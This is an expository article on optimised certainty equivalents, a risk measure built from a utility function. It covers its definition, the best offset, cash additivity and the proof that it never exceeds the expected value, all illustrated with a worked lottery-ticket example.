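# Optimised certainty equivalents: a risk measure built from a utility function, and when it equals the expected value

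## Random payoffs, utility and certainty equivalents

An optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) converts a random payoff into one sure amount of money. Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced it in 1986, and people in finance, operations research and machine learning have since used it when the average outcome is too crude a guide to a risky choice. It requires a utility function u, which assigns a value to each amount of money. One splits the payoff X into a fixed part η and a risky remainder X − η, and values the remainder with u. The OCE is sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }, where E is the expected value and sup (supremum) is the smallest number that the expression never exceeds for any choice of η. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, showed that the negative of the OCE is a convex risk measure, a kind of risk score that does not penalise diversification.

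The formula modifies an older quantity, the classical certainty equivalent, which itself needs only an expected value and a utility function.

### Expected value and concave utility

A random payoff X is an amount of money (in machine learning, of reward) that depends on chance. By convention, more is better. Its expected value, or mean, written E[X], is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that pays 0 or 100, each with probability 1/2, has expected value ½ · 0 + ½ · 100 = 50. Someone who holds thousands of independent tickets like this will collect close to 50 per ticket.

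The standard way to value a random payoff is by its expected value, an approach that Föllmer and Schied (2013), in *Probabilistic aspects of finance*, trace to the founders of probability theory and to Jacob Bernoulli in particular. A person who ranks payoffs by expected value alone is risk-neutral, and considers a ticket with an even chance of paying 100 or nothing as good as a sure 50. Many people would rather have a sure 40 than the ticket, giving up 10 on average to avoid the even chance of getting nothing. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, write that most people prefer a sure 50 to a 5 per cent chance of 1000, although both have an expected value of 50.

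Daniel Bernoulli gave an explanation in 1738. His example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Buying the ticket makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. Both face the same prizes and chances, so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each of them.

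A utility function u assigns a value u(t) to having the amount t. A person with utility u ranks payoffs by expected utility, E[u(X)], the probability-weighted average of these values. The function is concave if its graph never bends upward, so that each further unit of money adds no more value than the one before. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson gives the example of pounds, which add less utility the more of them a person already has. A straight line is also concave, and a person with u(t) = t is risk-neutral.

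A convenient concave example is exponential utility,

u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, with β > 0,

where a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. With β = 0.02 it gives u(0) = 0, u(40) = 27.53, u(50) = 31.61 and u(100) = 43.23. The first 50 adds 31.61 to utility and the second 50 only about 11.6. The expected utility of the ticket is ½ · 0 + ½ · 43.23 = 21.62, well short of the 27.53 that a sure 40 provides, and so this person takes the 40.

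Jensen's inequality explains such choices. For every concave u, E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]). For the ticket, this gives 21.62 ≤ 31.61. A person with concave utility therefore never prefers a random payoff to receiving its mean for certain.

Exponential utility also illustrates the supremum. With β = 0.02, u(t) rises towards 50 as t grows but never reaches it, so the function has no largest value and its supremum is 50. (The infimum is the largest number that the values never fall below.) Because losing 35 has utility −50.69 and no prize has a utility above 50, a person with this u refuses a coin toss between losing 35 and winning any sum, however large.

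The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this problem is not limited to exponential utility. According to Stefánsson, an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even bet to win 105 or lose 100 must also turn down an even bet to lose 2,000 or win an unlimited amount. This is a serious difficulty for concave utility as a description of how people feel about small bets. It matters less when an institution chooses u to penalise shortfalls, but β must still suit the size of the stakes, and 0.02 suits stakes of tens rather than thousands.

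### The classical certainty equivalent

Utility numbers have no natural unit, and 21.62 is hard to interpret alone. The certainty equivalent translates it back into money. It is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the random payoff:

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]),

where u⁻¹, the inverse of u, takes a utility and returns the amount of money that has it. The inverse exists when u is strictly increasing. The name, as Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, explain, comes from the fact that the utility of this sure amount equals the expected utility of X.

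For the ticket and exponential utility with β = 0.02, the task is to find the amount c with 50 · (1 − exp(−0.02c)) = 21.62. Dividing by 50 and rearranging gives exp(−0.02c) = 0.5677, and taking logarithms gives c = −50 · log 0.5677 = 28.31. The same steps for any payoff and any β lead to

CE(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

This person would swap the ticket for any sure amount above 28.31 and keep it if offered less. The difference between the mean and this amount, 50 − 28.31 = 21.69, is called the risk premium. It cannot be negative when u is concave, because Jensen's inequality gives E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]), and applying the increasing function u⁻¹ to both sides gives CE(X) ≤ E[X].

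The certainty equivalent does not change when u is replaced by v = a·u + b, with a positive and b any number. The expected utility becomes a·E[u(X)] + b. Inverting v means subtracting b, dividing by a and applying u⁻¹, which gives u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) again. With a = 0.02 and b = −1, for instance, exponential utility becomes v(t) = −exp(−0.02t). The ticket's expected utility changes from 21.62 to −0.5677, but its certainty equivalent is still 28.31. The ranking of payoffs also stays the same, so u and v describe the same attitude to risk.

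The OCE depends on the scale of the utility function u, because its formula adds an amount of money η to a utility. The usual remedy is to fix that scale in advance. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) instead modifies the OCE so that the best split of the payoff into η and the remainder depends on the person's attitude to risk and not on the scale chosen for u.

Another defect of the classical certainty equivalent is that adding a sure amount to a payoff need not raise the certainty equivalent by the same amount. Under the square-root utility u(t) = √t, the ticket has expected utility ½ · 0 + ½ · 10 = 5 and so a certainty equivalent of 5² = 25. If we add a sure 100, so that the ticket pays 100 or 200, expected utility rises to 12.07 and the certainty equivalent to 145.71, an increase of 120.71. The holder, like Bernoulli's rich man, is now wealthier and so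 less averse to the same gamble. Under exponential utility, the sure 100 raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 100, from 28.31 to 128.31. Bäuerle and Rieder note that, essentially, only linear and exponential utilities have this property.

### Risk measures, payoffs and losses

A rule that counts 100 in cash as 120.71 is of little use to a regulator who wants to know how much money a bank should hold in reserve. The regulator can instead use a risk measure, a rule ρ that assigns to each random payoff a number for how risky it is. By the convention in Hamel's *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018), a greater value means a higher risk. In Föllmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (2015), someone, typically a supervising agency, first decides which positions are acceptable, and ρ(X) is then the smallest amount of cash that makes X acceptable when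 added to it. Adding a sure amount m to a position therefore lowers its risk by exactly m.

Suppose the agency accepts a position whenever its certainty equivalent under exponential utility with β = 0.02 is at least 0. A person who paid 50 for the ticket ends up with −50 or +50. The certainty equivalent is 28.31 − 50 = −21.69, so the position needs 21.69 in extra cash to be acceptable. A person who got the ticket for free has a risk of −28.31, so they could give up 28.31 and still hold an acceptable position. In both cases the risk is the certainty equivalent with its sign reversed.

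Other definitions of acceptability require different amounts of capital. Value at Risk, long the industry standard, treats a position as acceptable when the probability of a loss does not exceed a set level. If that level is 5 per cent, the ticket bought for 50 needs the full 50 in added capital, because any smaller sum leaves a one-in-two chance of ending below zero.

Much of the literature on risk measures works with losses, whereas this example works with payoffs. In *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) let X stand for a loss, so positive values are bad. Converting from payoffs to losses reverses the sign of the payoff, L = −X, and replaces the utility u with the loss function ℓ(x) = −u(−x). This rotates the graph of u by a half-turn about the origin, which makes a concave function convex, so the penalty grows more than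 in proportion to the loss. Exponential utility becomes ℓ(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β, and the capital requirement becomes (1/β) log E[exp(βL)]. For the ticket bought for 50, the loss is +50 or −50 with equal chances, and with β = 0.02 the formula gives 21.69, with no sign to reverse.

Maximising a payoff becomes minimising a cost, so the supremum becomes an infimum. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state the OCE in both forms, with a supremum for rewards and an infimum for costs. The offset also changes sign, so an amount η set apart from the payoff corresponds to m = −η set apart from the loss. Authors use the letter X for either quantity, but if a formula has an infimum and a convex function, X is usually a loss.

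### Supergradients and the essential infimum

A concave function can have a kink, a point where its slope changes abruptly, and there the ordinary notion of slope breaks down. A supergradient takes its place. The number s is a supergradient of u at the point t₀ if the straight line with slope s through the graph at t₀ lies nowhere below the graph, that is, if

u(t) ≤ u(t₀) + s·(t − t₀) for every t.

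Where u is smooth, its only supergradient is the ordinary slope, but at a kink it has many. One example is the function k with k(t) = 2t for negative t and k(t) = t/2 otherwise, so that a loss of 10 counts as −20 and a gain of 10 as 5. At t = 0 the slope drops from 2 to 1/2, and every number from 1/2 to 2 is a supergradient there. Since 1 is one of them and k(0) = 0, k(t) ≤ t for every t.

A utility u is normalised if u(0) = 0 and 1 is a supergradient of u at 0. Writers on the OCE use this normalisation to fix the scale of u. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz express the supergradient condition through one-sided slopes, with the slope just to the right of 0 at most 1 and the slope just to the left at least 1. In *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025), the condition is written 1 ∈ ∂u(0), where ∂u(0) is the set of all supergradients at 0. Exponential utility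 meets the condition for every β, since its slope exp(−βt) equals 1 at t = 0.

Supergradients also give a short proof of Jensen's inequality. If s is a supergradient of u at E[X], then u(X) ≤ u(E[X]) + s·(X − E[X]). The last term has expectation zero, so taking expectations of both sides gives E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]). For the ticket and exponential utility with β = 0.02, the line touching the graph at 50 has slope 0.368. Its heights at 0 and 100 are 13.21 and 50.00, above the utilities 0 and 43.23, and the average of the two heights is 31.61, which is u(50).

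The essential infimum of a payoff is the largest amount that the payoff reaches or exceeds with probability 1. For the ticket it is 0. "Essential" means that events of probability zero are ignored. For example, suppose a payoff is −1000 if a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/2, and 50 otherwise. Its infimum is −1000, but its essential infimum is 50 because the probability of drawing exactly 1/2 is zero.

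In loss terms, the counterpart is the essential supremum, the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability zero. Blier-Wong and colleagues count it among the OCEs. Its loss function gives no penalty if the cash set aside covers the loss and an infinite penalty if it doesn't. The person who paid 50 for the ticket would need a reserve of 50, however small the probability of drawing the 0.

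## How the optimised certainty equivalent is defined

The optimised certainty equivalent of a payoff X under a utility function u is

OCE_u(X) = sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] },

where the offset η may be any real number, positive or negative. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state the usual conditions. The payoff X is bounded, meaning that its values lie between two finite limits, and u is concave, nondecreasing and normalised.

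The OCE is the supremum, over all offsets η, of η plus the expected utility of the remainder X − η.

For the ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, a simple utility function to use is

u(t) = t − 0.005t² for t up to 100, and u(t) = 50 for larger t.

The utility function's slope is 1 − 0.01t up to t = 100, falling from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 100, and the graph is flat after that. If the offset η is 25, the remainder is −25 or 75, with utilities −28.125 and 46.875. These average 9.375, and adding back the 25 gives a total of 34.375. Other offsets give the following totals.

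| Offset η | Remainder if the ticket pays 0 | Remainder if it pays 100 | Expected utility of the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | −25 | 75 | 9.375 | 34.375 |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | −12.5 | 37.5 |
| 75 | −75 | 25 | −40.625 | 34.375 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | −75 | 25 |

When η is at least 0, no remainder exceeds 100, so only the quadratic part of u matters and the total is 37.5 − 0.005(η − 50)². The best offset is therefore 50, and the OCE of the ticket is 37.5. The classical certainty equivalent under the same u is lower, at 29.29, because it applies u to the whole prize, so that winning 100 counts for only 50, while the OCE applies u only to what is left after the offset.

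### Consumption now and consumption later

Ben-Tal and Teboulle interpret the formula as a decision about when to consume. A person will receive an uncertain income X later, and consumes η now and X − η later. Consumption now counts at face value and later consumption at its expected utility, so the sum is the present value of the plan. The OCE is the largest present value over all choices of η.

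For the ticket, the best plan is to spend 50 before the draw, after which the person either has 50 left or owes 50. The formula allows debt because η can exceed the lowest possible payoff. A negative η is also allowed and means that the person sets money aside now to have more later.

The person has to choose η before the draw. If they could wait for the result, they would set η equal to whatever the ticket paid, leaving a remainder of 0, and would get 50 on average. The OCE is 12.5 lower because they have to commit in advance.

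Other authors describe the same calculation in terms of losses or prices. In Blier-Wong and colleagues, a person who faces a loss pays part of it in advance, and the OCE is their smallest possible total cost. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, compares the offset to a write-off, in which a firm books part of a future loss as certain today and is left with a smaller random one. Ben-Israel and Ben-Tal (1997), in *Duality and equilibrium prices in economics of uncertainty*, call the result a minimum selling price, so the ticket's owner should not sell it for less than 37.5. They also call it the "recourse certainty equivalent", a name from a branch of optimisation in which one makes a decision first and corrects it once the uncertain quantities are known.

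### What each condition on u is for

Concavity makes shortfalls weigh more than surpluses of the same size. In the example, a remainder of −50 has utility −62.5 and a remainder of +50 has utility 37.5. Concavity also makes the total concave in η. Once the total starts to fall as η increases, it never rises again, so a search for the best offset cannot stop at a local maximum that is lower than the overall maximum.

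Because u is nondecreasing, more money is never worse. The example utility is constant above 100 because the formula t − 0.005t² alone would decrease from there and return to 0 at t = 200, making a gain of 200 no better than nothing. Blier-Wong and colleagues also allow quadratic functions like this one, which lead to the mean-variance criterion, and reserve the term "standard OCE" for the nondecreasing case.

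Many authors let u take the value −∞ for amounts that the person must avoid. They then require u to be closed, meaning that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Suppose u(t) is 0 for t ≥ 0 and −∞ for negative t. The remainder must then never be negative, so the best offset for the ticket is 0, the essential infimum. If u were also −∞ at t = 0, every negative offset would be allowed but 0 would not, so there would be no best offset.

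The normalisation conditions, u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at 0, ensure that the OCE of a sure amount c is c. Taking η = c leaves a remainder of 0 and gives c + u(0) = c. No other offset does better, because u(t) ≤ t implies η + u(c − η) ≤ η + (c − η) = c.

Because u has slope 1 at 0, small amounts of money later count at almost face value. For example, u(1) = 0.995 and u(−1) = −1.005. With any other slope, the formula would give a positive value to a payoff that is always 0. Suppose the utility is 2u, which has slope 2 at 0. Setting aside 50 subtracts 50 now and adds 2 · 37.5 = 75 later, so the formula values the zero payoff at 25. With ½u, which has slope ½ at 0, the person would borrow instead. Borrowing 100 adds 100 now and subtracts ½ · 150 = 75 later, which again gives 25.

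A concave utility u with a positive, finite slope at 0 can be normalised by subtracting u(0) and dividing by u′(0). *Deep Hedging* (2021), which uses the OCE to judge trading strategies, does this. For example, −exp(−0.02t) becomes the normalised exponential utility (1 − exp(−0.02t))/0.02.

The square root √t has an infinite slope at 0, so Rockafellar first measures gains and losses from a starting amount b, replacing u(t) with u(b + t) − u(b), and then divides by the slope. With b = 100, the square root becomes 20 · (√(100 + t) − 10), and the OCE of the ticket is 44.08. With b = 1000, the OCE is about 49.4. A person's wealth enters the OCE through b, and as in Bernoulli's example, a richer person values the same ticket more highly.

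### The best offset

The best η follows from a marginal argument. Raising η by a small amount d adds d to the sure part. It also lowers the remainder by d in every case, which costs about d · E[u′(X − η)] in expected utility. At the best offset the gain and the cost balance, so

E[u′(X − η)] = 1.

In words, the expected marginal utility of money later equals the value of money now. For the ticket, the expected marginal utility is 1 − 0.01 · (50 − η), which equals 1 exactly when η = 50.

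If u has kinks, the slope to the left of a point, u′₋, can be greater than the slope to the right, u′₊. Raising η moves the remainder to the left, so the cost per unit is E[u′₋(X − η)]. Lowering η moves it to the right, and the gain per unit is E[u′₊(X − η)]. Neither change helps when

E[u′₊(X − η)] ≤ 1 ≤ E[u′₋(X − η)].

An example is the kinked function k from the previous section, with k(t) = 2t for negative t and k(t) = t/2 otherwise. At η = 0 the ticket's remainder is 0 or 100. The right-hand slopes of k at these two values average ½, and the left-hand slopes average ½ · 2 + ½ · ½ = 1.25. Since 1 lies between these averages, 0 is the best offset, and the OCE is ½ · 0 + ½ · 50 = 25.

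Every bounded payoff X has a best offset η. Arai, Asano and Nishide (2017) prove this in *Optimal Initial Capital Induced by the Optimized Certainty Equivalent* for a differentiable u with u(t) < t for negative t, and they show that the best offset lies between the lowest and highest values of X (strictly, the essential infimum and supremum). If η equals the lowest value, no remainder is negative, so the slope of u at each remainder is at most 1 and raising η slightly does not lower the total to first order. If η equals the highest value, no remainder is positive, so the slopes are at least 1 and the same is true of lowering η. The derivative of the total changes continuously between these two points, so it must be zero somewhere. For kinked utilities that are finite everywhere, the same comparison at the two ends shows that only this interval needs to be searched, and the total reaches a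 maximum there because it is continuous and the interval is closed.

Rockafellar proves that a best offset exists for any payoff with finite variance, even an unbounded one, if u(t) < t for every t other than 0. Without that condition, a best offset may not exist. For example, there is none when u(t) = 2t for negative t and u(t) = t otherwise, and X follows a normal distribution with mean 50. The total then equals 50 minus the average amount by which X falls short of η. Lowering η always shrinks this shortfall but never removes it, because X has no lowest value, so the total approaches 50 without reaching it. The OCE is still well defined as the supremum, which is 50.

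There can also be more than one best offset. If u(t) = 2t for negative t and 0 otherwise, every η from 0 to 100 gives the ticket a total of η + ½ · 2 · (−η) = 0. With u(t) = t, the total is 50 for every η. When offsets tie for best, Arai and colleagues take the largest, which they call the optimal initial capital and recommend as a way to set insurance premiums.

The best offset and the OCE generally differ. For the ticket, the best offset is 50 and the OCE is 37.5. Arai and colleagues show that the two always coincide only when u is exponential. With exponential u and β = 0.02, both are 28.31 for the ticket. Rockafellar uses "optimized certainty equivalent" for the offset that achieves the maximum, while most authors use it for the maximum itself.

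### Adding a sure amount

If X increases by a sure amount c, its OCE increases by exactly c. The proof is a change of variable. By definition,

OCE_u(X + c) = sup over η of { η + E[u(X + c − η)] }.

Write η = c + s. Then X + c − η = X − s, and as η runs over all real numbers, so does s. The expression becomes

c + sup over s of { s + E[u(X − s)] } = c + OCE_u(X).

This property, cash additivity, holds for every u, normalised or not, because the best offset rises by the amount of cash added. A person who pays 50 for the ticket ends up with −50 or +50, so their best offset is 0 instead of 50, and the OCE is −12.5 instead of 37.5. A regulator who accepts only positions with an OCE of at least 0 would therefore require 12.5 in extra cash.

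The classical certainty equivalent has no separate term for the payment, and under the same u it falls by only 41.09, from 29.29 to −11.80. Adding 100 to the ticket makes the outcomes 100 and 200. Every amount from 100 upwards has utility 50, so there is no single certainty equivalent. Computing the OCE does not require inverting u, and its value is 137.5.

The proof requires that η can take any value. If the person cannot spend anything in advance, η can be at most 0. The ticket is then worth 25, its expected utility, and the same ticket with an extra 50 is worth only 43.75.

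### Which utilities give the same OCE

The same change of variable shows that different utility functions can give the same OCE. Let v(t) = u(t + c) − c for some number c, which shifts the graph of u left by c and down by c. Then η + E[v(X − η)] = (η − c) + E[u(X − (η − c))]. The offset η under v gives the same total as the offset η − c under u, so the two suprema are equal. With c = 50 in the example, the best offset for the ticket rises from 50 to 100, and the OCE remains 37.5.

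This v is not normalised, since v(0) = u(50) − 50 = −12.5. In general v(0) = u(c) − c, so the shifted function is normalised only if u(c) = c. Some kinked functions satisfy this for a c other than 0. For instance, let u have slope 2 below 0, slope 1 from 0 to 30, and slope ½ above 30. Shifting it by c = 30 puts the stretch with slope 1 between −30 and 0. Both functions are normalised and give the ticket an OCE of 32.5, with offset 0 for the original and 30 for the shifted one.

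Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, unless the OCE is the mean, two functions generate the same OCE only if they differ by such a shift. If u(t) < t for every t other than 0, no shift is possible, so u is unique. It can then be recovered from the OCEs of gambles with a small chance of winning. Under the example utility, a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 has an OCE of 0.505. Dividing by the probability gives 50.5, and this ratio approaches u(100) = 50 as the probability shrinks towards 0.

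Multiplying u by a constant changes the OCE. The ticket's OCE is 37.5 under u, 68.75 under ½u, 50 under 2u and 4,901 under 100u, even though the ticket never pays more than 100.

### The objection of Wu and Xu

These numbers are troubling because u and 100u represent the same preferences. Qiong Wu and Huifu Xu make this objection in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, and their modified version applies u to the offset as well as to the remainder:

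M_u(X) = sup over η of { u(η) + E[u(X − η)] }.

Multiplying u by 100 now multiplies the expression by 100 and leaves the best offset η unchanged. For the ticket, the best offset is 25 and M_u is 31.25. With 100u, the offset is still 25 and the value is 3,125. If u is normalised, then u(η) ≤ η, so M_u never exceeds the OCE.

With this modification, M_u is a utility and not an amount of money. A sure 50 is best divided into two equal parts, so its value is 2 · u(25) = 43.75. M_u also loses cash additivity. If the person pays 50 for the ticket, M_u falls by only 43.75, from 31.25 to −12.5. To read the result as a price or a capital requirement, one has to count money now at its face value.

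The slope condition resolves the objection about scale when the utility u is smooth at 0. Exactly one multiple of u has slope 1 there, so u and 100u normalise to the same function and give the same OCE.

The normalisation conditions do not fix the scale of a utility with a kink at 0. The supergradients of k at 0 run from ½ to 2, so ½k, k and 2k all meet the conditions. The ticket's OCE is 25 under k but 50 under both ½k and 2k. Rockafellar notes that one may divide a kinked utility by any number between its two slopes at 0, and this choice affects the result. Anyone using a kinked utility has to choose both slopes deliberately, since they express an exchange rate between present and future money as well as an attitude to risk.

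A difference in economic interpretation also remains after normalisation. In the OCE, spending 50 today counts for 50, while having 50 left over later counts for 37.5. Wu and Xu instead assume that consumption has diminishing value at any date, as standard models of consumption and investment do, and they also consider separate utility functions for the two dates. The OCE is the case in which the utility of present consumption is linear.

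### From stochastic constraints to a risk measure

The OCE came from work on optimisation problems with random constraints, such as choosing a production plan that has to meet an unknown demand, and only later became a risk measure. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (1986) studied these problems in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*. A standard tool for constrained problems is the Lagrangean, which adds a penalty for violating each constraint to the original objective. When the constraints are random, the penalty is random too, so they replaced it with its certainty equivalent. This gives a problem that has no randomness and penalises plans that violate the constraints on average. To develop a duality theory, in which a second optimisation problem gives bounds on the first, they introduced what they called a "new certainty equivalent".

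Their 1987 paper, *Penalty Functions and Duality in Stochastic Programming Via ϕ-Divergence Functionals*, approached the subject through probabilities. It builds a penalty from a φ-divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and uses a transform from convex analysis to link each divergence to a utility function. The abstract contains the phrase "a new type of certainty equivalent concept", which might suggest that the OCE dates from this paper.

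Today's formula appears to date from 1986. Ben-Tal and Teboulle give that year for the OCE in their 2007 article, and Arai and colleagues attribute the formula to the 1986 paper. Arai and colleagues also note that Section 6 of that paper has a result similar to their own theorem on the best offset, but with the stronger assumption that u is strictly concave. Blier-Wong and colleagues credit the 1987 paper with the connection to φ-divergences.

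Finance researchers had by 2007 listed properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and convex risk measures were defined in 2002. Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev had also shown in 2000 that the average of the worst losses, a popular risk measure, is the minimum of an expression with a free offset. In 2007 Ben-Tal and Teboulle returned to their formula, named it the "optimized certainty equivalent" in their paper's title, and proved that its negative is a convex risk measure. They also showed that the average of the worst losses is a special case, obtained from a utility function with a single kink.

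## Why it never exceeds the expected value

The ticket that pays 0 or 100 has a mean of 50 and, under the quadratic utility of the previous section, an OCE of 37.5. For a normalised utility, no payoff has an OCE above its mean:

OCE_u(X) ≤ E[X].

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, credit this inequality to Ben-Tal and Teboulle. It has two short proofs that use different properties of u.

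### A proof from u(t) ≤ t

A normalised utility satisfies u(t) ≤ t for every t, so money left for later never counts for more than its face value. For any offset η, this gives

η + E[u(X − η)] ≤ η + E[X − η] = E[X].

Taking η now leaves X − η for later. Expected value counts money now and money later equally, so η cancels and η + E[X − η] = E[X]. Because the utility function satisfies u(t) ≤ t, the total η + E[u(X − η)] is at most E[X] for every η, and so is the supremum over η, which is the optimised certainty equivalent.

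This proof uses only the condition that u(t) ≤ t for every t, which is also necessary for the inequality to hold for every payoff. Suppose u(c) > c for some amount c, and take the payoff that is always 0. The offset η = −c leaves a remainder of c and gives a total of −c + u(c), which is above 0, so the OCE exceeds the mean.

### A proof from Jensen's inequality

The second proof compares X with the sure amount E[X]. If u is concave, Jensen's inequality applies to the remainder X − η, whose mean is E[X] − η:

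η + E[u(X − η)] ≤ η + u(E[X] − η).

Since u is concave, Jensen's inequality gives η + E[u(X − η)] ≤ η + u(E[X] − η) for every offset η. The right-hand side is the total for a person who receives E[X] for certain and chooses the same offset. Taking the supremum over η on both sides gives OCE_u(X) ≤ OCE_u(E[X]). The normalisation of u makes the OCE of a sure amount equal to that amount, so OCE_u(X) ≤ E[X].

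The argument also works in stages. If two coin tosses each pay 0 or 50, the total payoff is 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its OCE under the quadratic utility is 43.75. Replacing the second toss with its mean of 25 makes the payoff 25 or 75 and raises the OCE to 46.875. Replacing the first toss as well leaves a sure 50, which is the expected value. Averaging out part of the randomness never lowers the OCE when u is concave, a property called strong risk aversion. Blier-Wong and colleagues use the same step to show that the mean bounds a much wider class of risk measures, including many that are not OCEs.

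### What concavity adds

In practice one usually checks the normalisation by confirming that u(0) = 0 and that the slope there is 1, which makes the line y = t tangent to the graph of u at 0. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangents, so u(t) ≤ t for every t. Without concavity, the two checks do not ensure this for larger amounts. For example, u(t) = t + t³ passes both, but u(10) = 1,010.

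A utility can also satisfy u(t) ≤ t without being concave. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) defines the OCE for any nondecreasing u with u(0) = 0 and u(t) ≤ t, and obtains the bound by the first proof.

Blier-Wong and colleagues give an example in which the bound survives but the second proof fails. They call the risk measure χ. In payoff terms, its utility is

u(t) = t − 1 for negative t, and u(t) = 0 otherwise.

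Here u penalises a shortfall by its size plus a fixed 1 and gives a surplus no value. This function is not concave, because it jumps at 0, but u(t) ≤ t everywhere. The ticket's best offset is 100, which leads to a shortfall of 100 half the time, so its OCE is 100 − ½ · 101 = 49.5.

A 1/4 chance of losing 2 and a 1/2 chance of losing 1 both have a mean of −0.5. The first has an OCE of −0.75 and the second an OCE of −1, because the fee is due twice as often in the second. The second payoff is a partly averaged version of the first, so averaging out some of the randomness has lowered the OCE. Both OCEs are still below −0.5, consistent with the first proof.

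### Utilities without the normalisation

If u(t) = 2t, the ticket's total is η + 2 · (50 − η) = 100 − η, which grows without limit as η falls, so the supremum is infinite. If u(t) = t/2, the total is 25 + η/2, which grows without limit as η rises, so the supremum is again infinite.

With a normalised concave utility, an offset outside the range of the payoff never beats the best one inside it. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves this for payoffs between 0 and some maximum. The proof requires a slope of at most 1 to the right of 0, which rules out u(t) = 2t, whose slope there is 2.

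Other utilities without the normalisation give a finite OCE that can still exceed the mean. Let a be the supremum of u(t) − t over all t, which is also the OCE of the payoff that is always 0. Then u(t) ≤ t + a, and the first proof gives

OCE_u(X) ≤ E[X] + a.

For half the quadratic utility, a is 25, and the ticket's OCE of 68.75 is above its mean of 50 but below the bound of 75. The comparison from Jensen's inequality still holds, since a sure 50 has an OCE of 75. The person still prefers the sure 50, but the OCE of a sure amount no longer equals that amount. For u(t) = 2t, a is infinite, so the bound does not limit the OCE.

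### The gap as an average penalty

The first proof discards the difference between t and u(t). Keeping it gives an exact formula for the gap E[X] − OCE_u(X). Let

g(t) = t − u(t),

which is never negative when u(t) ≤ t, and is 0 at t = 0 when u(0) = 0. Substituting u(t) = t − g(t) into the total for an offset η gives

η + E[X − η] − E[g(X − η)] = E[X] − E[g(X − η)].

Making the total as large as possible therefore means making the average of g as small as possible:

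E[X] − OCE_u(X) = inf over η of E[g(X − η)].

The function g is a penalty for X landing away from η, and the gap is the smallest average penalty over all choices of η. The η that gives this smallest penalty is also the best offset. Adding a sure amount to X moves this η by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged.

For the quadratic utility, g(t) = 0.005t² as long as t is at most 100. The average penalty for the ticket, for η between 0 and 100, is

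0.005 · E[(X − η)²] = 0.005 · (Var(X) + (E[X] − η)²),

where Var(X) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The best centre is the mean, 50. The ticket's variance is 2,500, so the gap is 0.005 · 2,500 = 12.5, which agrees with the OCE of 37.5.

Exponential utility with β = 0.02 penalises a shortfall more than a surplus of the same size, so the best centre is below the mean. With the centre at the mean, the penalty is 35.91 if the ticket pays 0 and 18.39 if it pays 100, an average of 27.15. Moving the centre down to 28.31 changes the penalties to 9.77 and 33.61, and the average falls to 21.69. No other centre gives a lower average, so the gap between the expected value and the optimised certainty equivalent is 21.69.

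Unexpectedly high payoffs count as spread too. A 1 per cent chance of winning 10,000, with nothing otherwise, has a mean of 100. The quadratic utility is flat above 100, so the penalty for landing t above the centre is t − 50 once t exceeds 100, which for this prize is almost the whole amount. The OCE is about 0.505, so the gap is about 99.5 even though the payoff can never lose money.

Statisticians use the same construction to measure error. In *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026) work with losses and call risk minus the mean the "deviation". They show that the deviation equals the smallest "error" of the loss around a constant, and that the constant that minimises the error is also the best amount to set aside in the risk formula. With squared error, this constant is the mean. If the error instead grows in proportion to distance, but at different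 rates above and below the constant, the constant is a quantile, a value that the loss stays below with a given probability.

Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, apply this to choosing where to put sensors. They want to predict a quantity such as the concentration of a contaminant downstream, so they look for the placement that leaves the least spread in the prediction. A symmetric penalty suits cases where errors in both directions matter equally. If only high concentrations are dangerous, they recommend a penalty that weights that side more. They also note that a multiple of the variance can be written as an average penalty of this kind, but a multiple of the standard deviation cannot.

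### Bounds from below

Because the OCE is a supremum, the total for any single offset is a lower bound. Three choices are especially simple.

If the fixed amount is the worst outcome (strictly, the essential infimum), the remainder is never negative, so its expected utility is at least 0 and the total is at least the worst outcome. The OCE is the supremum of these totals over all fixed amounts, so it is also at least the worst outcome. Since it never exceeds the mean, it lies between the two.

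Choosing η = 0 gives E[u(X)], the expected utility of the whole payoff, so the OCE is at least that large. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* describes the OCE as "sandwiched" between the mean and expected utility.

One can also choose the amount M that solves

E[u(X − M)] = 0.

The total is then M + 0 = M. The actuary Hans Bühlmann defined M through the "principle of zero utility". It is the price at which buying X is as good as doing nothing, which has utility u(0) = 0. M is a different quantity from the M_u of Wu and Xu.

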